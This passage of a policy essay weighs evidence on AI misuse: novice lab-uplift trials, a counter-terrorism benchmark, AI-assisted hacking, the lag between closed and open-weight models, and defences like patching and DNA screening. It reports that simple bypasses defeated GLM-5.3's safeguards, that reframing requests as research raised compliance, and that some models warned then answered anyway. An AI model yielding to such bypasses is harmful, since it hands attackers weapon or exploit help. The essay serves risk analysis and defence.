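| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. The 95% confidence interval includes anything from a success rate about a quarter as high with models to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of one group and 40% of the other to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is reasonable evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

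Some results suggest a moderate effect. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the staff tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

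Both groups of participants rated YouTube more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Those who used the models most were no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

Specialists had expected much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks. The virologists' median of 40% was furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

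The trial may overstate or understate the danger. The organisers supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified, so completing all three is much easier than making a weapon at home. But participants could not study in the evenings or ask anyone for help, both of which a motivated attacker would do. Four new frontier models also came out during the trial. A co-organiser, writing for METR, admits that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the danger, and proposes running one every six months.

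### What later studies found

Models help much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each. With models, novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone. On three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

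The models often did better without the novices, though, which suggests that much of the gain came from people passing on a model's answer, sometimes after making it worse. A correct answer is all that a written test requires, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out.

The gap between the two studies could mean that novices struggle with hands-on work or that the models gave them bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked for the cause in the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They concentrated on assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle.

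However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models' bad advice therefore explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

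Perfect advice on choosing a plan might have doubled the model group's success rate, but most participants would still have failed. Sixty of the 77 people in the group got as far as ordering materials. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. Even that may be too high, because the people who found the right plan were probably more capable than the rest.

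Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates written exercises on virology and catastrophic attacks. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but the graders did not judge even the best plans fully workable. An expert who needs help with two steps out of twenty is closer to succeeding than a novice who needs help with all of them, so a smaller gain for the expert could be more dangerous. The METR essay predicts that trials to measure this gain in teams of experts will be substantially harder to run, since organisers must recruit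 the experts and decide what counts as success in novel research.

Agents may reduce an attacker's need for expertise by operating specialised software themselves. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models on programs that scientists use to design proteins and predict how viruses evade immunity. Many of the models scored about 80% when asked which program performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could run two of the programs, though most made mistakes in some attempts. Leading closed models often refused or had their answers blocked, particularly when the task involved viral proteins, so an unguarded model would have an advantage on those tasks. But the study tested agents without human users, and only on the first stages of design.

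A new laboratory trial would be much better evidence about current models. MATS's *Active Site*, a notice for research fellows, mentions a second novice study in 2026, which the organisers expected to produce chat logs and weekly notebooks. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with access to models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts are weak evidence, because the forecasters' first predictions were far off and models have improved quickly since.

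### Hands and materials

Sceptics think that better advice will not help much because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that these skills come from hands-on mentoring and not from reading, however much of the internet a model was trained on. They include muscle memory and the ability to judge by sight or touch whether a delicate procedure is going well. Living organisms are also sensitive to how people handle them, so the same instructions can work for one person and fail for another.

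*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also describes skill, more than knowledge, as the usual obstacle for an untrained person. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Those with the model tended to do better, but with ten people the difference could easily be chance.

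Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures in weeks to months. By their estimate, only diagnosing undocumented failures takes years to learn. Basic competence is not rare, since about 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering living things.

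The Active Site trial supports both sides. Among participants with only the internet, 55% learned to grow human cells to the required standard, which the organisers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only 12% produced the virus, which Active Site considers easier to make than influenza. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. This is the most important claim in their argument, and outsiders can't easily check it, because a convincing public demonstration would show people how to carry out the misuse.

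Models could matter most for the skills that take years to learn, because a model that is good at troubleshooting can replace some of a mentor's experience. The o3 result suggests that models already have much of the relevant knowledge. But the person at the bench has to notice what went wrong and describe it, and 40% of the trial participants who had models never uploaded a picture. Future users will probably be better at this, especially if cameras and software do more of the observing for them.

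A model can explain what to buy and suggest substitutes, but an attacker still needs a laboratory, and someone has to sell them the equipment and the DNA. The trial left out this whole stage, so it didn't measure how many people would get through it.

### Guns, bombs and planning

Most terrorists use much simpler weapons, and here the evidence that models help is stronger, though the harm is smaller. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to disrupt terrorists' use of the internet, ran the 2026 test of 27 models in which two stripped copies complied with nearly every request. The test, the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, covered 23 open-weight and four closed models. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to questions about topics including explosives, planning and avoiding detection.

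About a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, meaning that they added something to ordinary web research. To judge this, the organisation had an AI agent run equivalent searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much each answer added. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

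Each question was a single attempt, with no jailbreak and no follow-up after a refusal, so the models were not tested against a persistent attacker. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%. In 15% of cases, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered anyway. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning, secrecy and autonomous operations.

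Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound, which is fair as a measure of what models will output. But they may overstate how much the models add to what an attacker can do, because nobody tested the answers in practice, and a person might misread good instructions or fail to follow them. The average across 27 models also matters less than it seems, since an attacker can choose the most helpful one.

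Outside the laboratory, the organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The figures show that terrorists use these tools, but not that the models caused the deaths. Someone who asked a chatbot about a target might have attacked it anyway, and the count doesn't separate such cases from plots that would have failed without the help.

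Some terrorism researchers accept that terrorists use AI but expect it to do little more than make them more efficient. Terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and many of the predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical. Tech Against Terrorism agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is just such a tool, and no company can monitor its use or close the user's account.

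That reply is convincing for small models, which can run on an ordinary computer, but weaker for a model the size of Kimi K3. Efficiency also matters more for some attacks than for others. Saving a week of planning may make little difference to a shooting, whereas a biological project that would take an amateur ten years might never happen unless something shortens it.

### More hacking of a familiar kind

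Cyberattacks are the clearest case of large-scale AI-assisted misuse. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that attackers were using existing methods, only faster, more cheaply and more persistently. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

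On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). According to both warnings, the attacks are happening at scale, but neither shows how many would have succeeded without AI.

Attackers clearly use cheap open models, but the resold accounts show that they also get what they need from models on a company's servers. Removing every open model would therefore have made these attacks more expensive without stopping all of them.

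The harm can still grow even if, as the centre believes, good practice would prevent nearly all of it. If an organisation's defences stop 99 attempts in 100, ten times as many attempts still lead to ten times as many break-ins. Many organisations are also slow to install updates or use old systems they can't easily replace. Cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target victims who were previously too small to bother with.

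Most of the attacks that the centre described probably used models weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became available to download only in early November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, could already do some of a hacker's work as well as give advice. In a joint British and American evaluation, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems, and its safety training did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

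### Is the information online anyway?

A common objection to restricting models is that anyone determined enough could find the same information with a search engine. Most of the studies above gave the comparison group internet access, so they test this objection better than the usual arguments about individual recipes.

The laboratory results support the objection fairly well. People with Google and YouTube finished the core tasks about as often as people who also had the best models of mid-2025. If the models had provided decisive information that the internet group couldn't find, the difference should have been larger.

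Results from tasks done on a computer count against the objection that the information is already online. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had the same internet access with and without models, yet were four times as accurate with them. The facts they needed may well have been online, but they had to find them, judge which ones applied and combine them, and the models did much of that work.

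Tech Against Terrorism adds that the objection is based on the idea of a single decisive disclosure. A model can also correct misunderstandings, help choose a target and encourage someone who is wavering, and these small effects may build up over a long conversation. This is plausible, but the pilot tested only single answers, so it provides no evidence of how large the combined effect is.

The objection applies least to hacking. Attackers have long been able to read about how to exploit software, but an agent can do the work for them, at any hour and against many targets at once.

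However, it usefully points out that comparing a model with the internet measures what AI adds, not what removing its safeguards adds. An attacker without an unguarded model can still use an ordinary one. In the study of screen-based tasks, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. For such requests, an unguarded model would have added very little. It adds more where closed models now refuse reliably, as Claude and GPT-6 Astra increasingly do on dangerous biology, so its advantage grows as their safeguards improve.

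### No biological massacre so far

As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have used AI to commit a mass-casualty biological attack. People who think the risk is exaggerated often cite this, and it does support their view, but how strongly depends on what they are arguing against.

Suppose that without AI such an attack would happen on average once in 50 years, which is a made-up figure. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of $r$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

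$$e^{-rt}.$$

Over two years, the chance of no attack is about 96% if models make no difference, and 82% if they have made attacks five times as frequent. After two years without an attack, someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of the fivefold increase only from 50% to 46%. But if models had made attacks a hundred times as frequent, the chance of two years without one would be only about 2%. The record is therefore good evidence against the idea that capable models immediately cause a wave of attacks, but almost useless for detecting a moderate increase in a very small risk.

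Two years may also be too generous. A biological project can take many months, and an attacker who started with a capable downloadable model in late 2025 might still be working on it. The record would also omit people who tried and failed in private, and attempts that the police stopped without announcing it.

Anthropic interpreted its five biology cases cautiously for similar reasons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude". The article also describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The question combined present and future risk, so the result doesn't show how many experts think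 AI already increases the risk.

We also can't predict from the quiet period what will happen when models improve. An amateur who gets stuck at the tenth of twelve steps causes no more deaths than one who gives up at the second, so the statistics would not show the difference. In the Active Site trial, people with models got further but did not finish more often. One would expect this pattern if uplift were growing but had not yet produced any successes, or if models help with the easy steps and the last ones stay hard.

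## How much time do defenders have before a dangerous capability can be downloaded, and what can they do with it?

A new ability usually appears in a closed model some months before it appears in one that anyone can download. During those months, the developer can see who uses it and cut people off, and defenders can prepare for a downloadable version, which nobody can control in this way. This open-weight lag matters more as safeguards on closed models improve, because attackers who can't get past them have to wait for a downloadable model.

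### Measuring the lag

Researchers score an open-weight model on a set of tests, then look for the first closed model that did at least as well. The lag is the time between the two releases, and it grows by a day each day until the next major open-weight release shortens it. Raschka (2026) measured it with a general index of ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

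The lag at release is the shortest wait for any of the new model's capabilities, since weaker models may have had some of them earlier. Claude Fable 5, which is weaker than Fable 5.1, came out on June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have been the first open-weight model to overtake Fable 5. Defenders therefore had 148 days to prepare for a downloadable model as capable as Fable 5, but only 64 for one as capable as Fable 5.1. The head start may be longer, since a developer can have a model for months before selling it, but the extra time helps only if the developer warns someone.

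In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few simulated networks, and because a model may get stuck in one through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

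The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, reached a similar result, judging GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking but only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of one research group's findings, shows the opposite pattern, with a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. The hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

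| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

These figures don't form a trend, because each source used different tests, and the choice of tests greatly affects the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that this happened with Kimi K3, which had excellent scores but seemed brittle. A company's network is more like a private test, since nobody trained the model on it,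 so the lag that matters for security may be longer than the headline figures.

### What Kimi K3 could do

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, around the time Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They ran the American models without their usual filters to compare the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get out of them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

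One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, the most serious kind being one that lets the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%.

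The other test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3, unhindered by its safeguards, averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

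The averages make Kimi K3 look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

A real network might be harder to attack, though. The simulated one had no staff defending it and no alarms that a failed attempt could set off, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

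Trying again is also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models could always solve, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone could attempt the simulated network about 70 times with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, although a model that always gets stuck at the same step gains little from further runs.

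Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found both progress and a remaining gap. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve anything in Irregular's set of long hacking scenarios. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so within months. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 knows nearly as much about hacking as the closed models but is worse at recovering from setbacks and keeping a long operation going. That is somewhat reassuring for companies with good defences, because those defences cause setbacks for attackers.

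### What could lengthen or shorten it

In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on one general index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin's average lag over 18 benchmarks, which was flat at just under five months, has been a better guide.

A similar extrapolation is possible from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compares the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. In September, the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. Since the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, the lag was

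$$5.5 \times \log_2 1.74 \approx 4.4 \text{ months}.$$

The open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. Dborin's experience is a good reason not to base a security plan on that date, and Mozilla itself writes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

The uneven distribution of computing power should help to maintain the gap. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, whose companies make most of the leading open-weight models. But a shortage of chips is more likely to delay a company than to stop it, because methods improve and matching last year's model takes less computing power than building it did.

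Chinese companies may make up for some of this by training on the answers of American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, and suggests that it would explain why Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than on general tests. A White House memorandum from April 2026 likewise said that such copies match the original only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always is, and gives GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. If open models advance largely by imitation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by catching the imitators. It would also be hard for the lag to reach zero, since someone has to build a model before others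 can copy it.

Closed developers also get feedback from their users, most of which the publisher of a downloadable model never sees. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead by training continuously on this feedback. In the longer run, it argues, the gap depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue to pay for the next model.

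### The case for using the time

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a new ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". The first company to build the ability spends an enormous amount, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Confining the ability to a few trusted developers would therefore mean controlling more and more people with increasing strictness. Toner would rather governments accept that it will spread and use the buffer to prepare. Clark has a similar worry about Kimi K3, because most AI policy assumes there are only a few companies for a government to deal with, and that stops being true once a capable model can be downloaded.

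The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Their *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, because the dangerous part is a link or attachment that the sender adds later. The mail service can scan the link and block the message, whether a person or a model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers should test models mainly to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

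This argument is convincing for many kinds of misuse, including some in biology. Claude could not have known from the text of a grant application whether a military institute or a hospital would use the result. But the email example works because a filter already exists between the sender and the victim. Defenders can't rely on a downstream defence, one that works regardless of the model's output, until someone has built it.

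How quickly it has to exist depends on three lengths of time. Let $L$ be the lag, $A$ the time an attacker needs to prepare an attack after downloading the model, and $D$ the time defenders need to build a protection and put it to use. If defenders start when the closed model comes out, they finish before the first attack as long as

$$D \le L + A.$$

In hacking, $A$ can be a day or two, so defences have to be in place before the lag runs out. A biological weapon takes much longer to prepare, which gives defenders more time. A protection that arrives three months late leaves three months of exposure but still stops later attacks. That delay may be tolerable when each attack does limited damage, but much less so when the first attack could start a pandemic.

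### Firefox and its 140 days

Hacking provides a real example. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into complete attacks by itself. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), the company launched Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on sale, giving selected organisations early access so that they could fix their software first.

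| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected defenders |
| August 14 | Z.AI announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| August 25 | Z.AI publishes the weights |
| September 17 to October 26 | Mozilla releases six versions of Firefox, and GLM-5.3 can break into each of them |
| October 27 | Mozilla fixes a flaw that the most recent of these attacks relied on |

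The defenders used their time well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate, *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla had already worked with an older model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that this model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as severe, almost a fifth as many severe flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better ways of steering them and filtering out false alarms, so part of the improvement came from practice.

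The head start ended when Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company postponed the release of the weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on August 25, three days before the new date. That was 140 days after Mythos Preview was announced.

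The delay achieved little. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI had added systems to screen requests and monitor GLM-5.3, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. When Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways around these protections in simulated tests, 64% to 100% of attempts succeeded. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but other tests of GLM-5.3 also met little resistance.

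GLM-5.3 may also have been less capable than Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that both can build complete attacks without help, but that doesn't mean they do it equally well. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months is longer than 140 days. This could mean that GLM-5.3 is less capable, or it could partly reflect a different choice of dates, but the difference didn't matter for Firefox.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The attacker could read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The preparation and earlier experiments had cost more than $100,000, so the first attacker to do this would pay far more than $1,000. No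 provider of the model refused or blocked the work, which Ament and colleagues had described as a security exercise. They also spent around $100,000 trying to break into Chrome the same way, and failed.

The attacks worked even though Firefox was one of the best-prepared programs in the world. Mozilla develops the browser in public, so anyone can read a fix and see where the flaw was before the update reaches users. Programmers call the time between the fix and the update the patch gap. It used to be fairly safe, because working backwards from a fix to an attack took a rare expert a long time. Now a model can do it before the update arrives. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw, which nobody had published and which months of searching had evidently missed.

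Defenders will probably miss some flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and defenders and attackers each find 90% of them. If they search independently, the attackers will find about nine of the ten flaws the defenders missed, and they may need only one or two. If both use similar models that tend to find the same flaws, the attackers will find far fewer of those ten. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to the strongest model, since they can then search with a tool at least as good as the one attackers will have later.

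### Where the software defences fall short

Early access can begin on the day a developer finishes a model, but it reaches only the organisations the developer selects. Z.AI argued that maintainers of free software and small security teams should have such tools too, and presented GLM-5.3 as the way to provide them. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from it. But publishing the weights gives the model to everyone, including attackers, at the same time, so small teams get no head start.

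Finding flaws now takes days or weeks, and getting the fixes to users has become the slower step. Firefox and Chrome release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 turned a published fix into an attack in less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes secret until they can release them, and move them from test versions to the main release faster. They also advise against fixing several flaws together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

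Attackers can use a security update to find the flaw it fixes, even when the program's source code is private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security updates for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model built eight attacks that took full control of the computer. It also built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox updates. The method works best against people who haven't installed the update. Some never will, because they run equipment that nobody maintains, such as a hospital scanner or a factory controller. A discovery by Project Glasswing can leave them worse off, because the fix can reveal a flaw that attackers might otherwise not have found.

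Even so, software seems a fairly good case for Toner's approach. A developer can write a fix once and copy it to every user for almost nothing. Ordinary good practice would have stopped most of the attacks that Britain's cyber security centre saw in the autumn. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall, and the Firefox result doesn't settle it. If browsers updated daily instead of weekly, an attacker using the same model would have much less time. Daily updates would still leave attackers the flaws that nobody has found, and new code keeps adding more.

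### The harder case of biology

A report by the research organisation RAND proposes nine measures against biological weapons made with AI. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), the measures aim to control dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, but that no single layer of protection would be enough.

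There seems to be no series of estimates of the lag in biology like the ones for hacking, and AISI warns against applying its own figures to other subjects. Scores for general ability give a rough idea of the lag. Claude Fable 5, the model on which Anthropic restricted biology questions, came out on June 9, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score, was available for anyone to download on November 4, just under five months later. It may well be weaker in biology, and developers could make the lag there much longer by filtering dangerous biology out of their training data.

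Suppose, however, that it is just as good, and that a group downloaded it on November 4 and needs a year to make and release a virus. Defenders would then have from June 9, 2026 to November 4, 2027, which is almost 17 months, and only the first five come from the lag. The year of laboratory work is invented, but it shows why the attacker's slowness could matter more than the model's release date. What defenders could do in that time varies greatly by defence.

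Screening DNA orders could stop the group before it had a virus. Companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The comparison is quick, but getting every company to do it is slow. An industry group has run a voluntary scheme since 2009, but sellers outside it may not check, and some laboratories have machines that make short pieces of DNA on the spot. The software also needs updating. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening programs failed to recognise them. The makers of the programs spent months on an update, which caught about 97% of the most worrying designs. Seventeen months is enough time for an update like that. It is probably also enough for one country to make screening compulsory by law, but not for every country to do so.

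Restricting data would work even earlier, by keeping the most useful results from the model and its user. Much of what drug companies know is already secret, so Guerra worries more about the tools and data that universities publish, and suggests giving verified scientists access to them in tiers. Tiered access would take time to organise and would slow some research, and it can't take back what people have already copied.

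Disease surveillance starts to help once people are ill. The first known patients with Covid-19 developed symptoms in early December 2019. The Chinese authorities announced a cluster of cases on December 31, and scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020. By then the virus had spread for about six weeks with almost nobody looking for it. Programmes that sequence genetic material from sewage and travellers might detect a new virus sooner, but they can find only what they sample, and many countries have none.

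Vaccines take longer still. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine that had passed a large trial on December 2, 2020, 326 days after the virus's sequence was published. That was extremely fast by earlier standards. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If the imaginary group's virus came out on November 4, 2027 and the world responded as it did to Covid-19, the first vaccine would be ready in early November 2028.

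A longer lag would not have brought that date forward by much, because nobody can finish a vaccine before knowing which virus it is for. Vaccine developers can still use the time to build factories, plan trials and prepare prototypes for whole families of viruses. An international programme that began in 2021 aims to cut the wait for a vaccine to 100 days. With software, defenders can fix the specific problem in advance. Mozilla could use Mythos Preview to find and fix the same flaws that an attacker would have found later.

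This is the main reason to think, as Amodei does, that biology favours the attacker more than software does. A fix for Firefox can reach 200 million users within days, while a vaccine has to reach each person separately. Suppose that the number of cases meanwhile doubles every three days. Thirty days' delay in noticing lets one case become about 1,000. In 100 days, one case would double 33 times, and

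$$2^{33} \approx 8.6 \text{ billion},$$

which is more than the number of people alive. In reality growth would slow as the virus ran out of people to infect. But a vaccine in 100 days, which nobody has yet achieved, would still come too late if people did nothing else.

Attackers also have disadvantages. They have to buy materials, may get stuck on a step they can't learn from a model, and can't test the result on a population without revealing it. At each of these points, a seller or the police could stop the project, or it could fail through bad luck, whereas a hacker can do everything at a computer. The RAND report also treats public health preparation as a deterrent, since a group has less reason to start an outbreak it expects to stay small. That would not deter somebody who underestimates the preparations or doesn't care whether the outbreak spreads.

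The arithmetic also shows that the most important preparations are those that slow the spread. If masks, cleaner indoor air and staying at home lengthened the doubling time from three days to 15, one case would become about 100 cases after 100 days instead of billions. These measures work against almost any airborne virus, so governments can buy masks and install air filters before anyone knows what the attacker will make.

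## Could dangerous weights be kept from release, and should they be?

Defenders have a head start only while developers keep their strongest models on their own servers. A developer can extend that head start by publishing weights later, limiting access to people it has vetted, or never publishing. Governments could require any of these steps, but few current rules cover the decision to publish. A single developer that publishes an equally capable model can end the head start, even if all the others withhold their weights.

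### Between full release and none

In a staged release, the developer gradually widens access and watches what people do before deciding whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer might start with a small group of testers and later let customers retrain the model on the developer's machines. The developer would typically leave the customers' training data unrestricted, to see how people would misuse the weights if they were published. This should reveal careless and opportunistic misuse. But anyone with a serious plan has good reason to wait for the weights, so finding little misuse during the trial is weak evidence about the most dangerous users.

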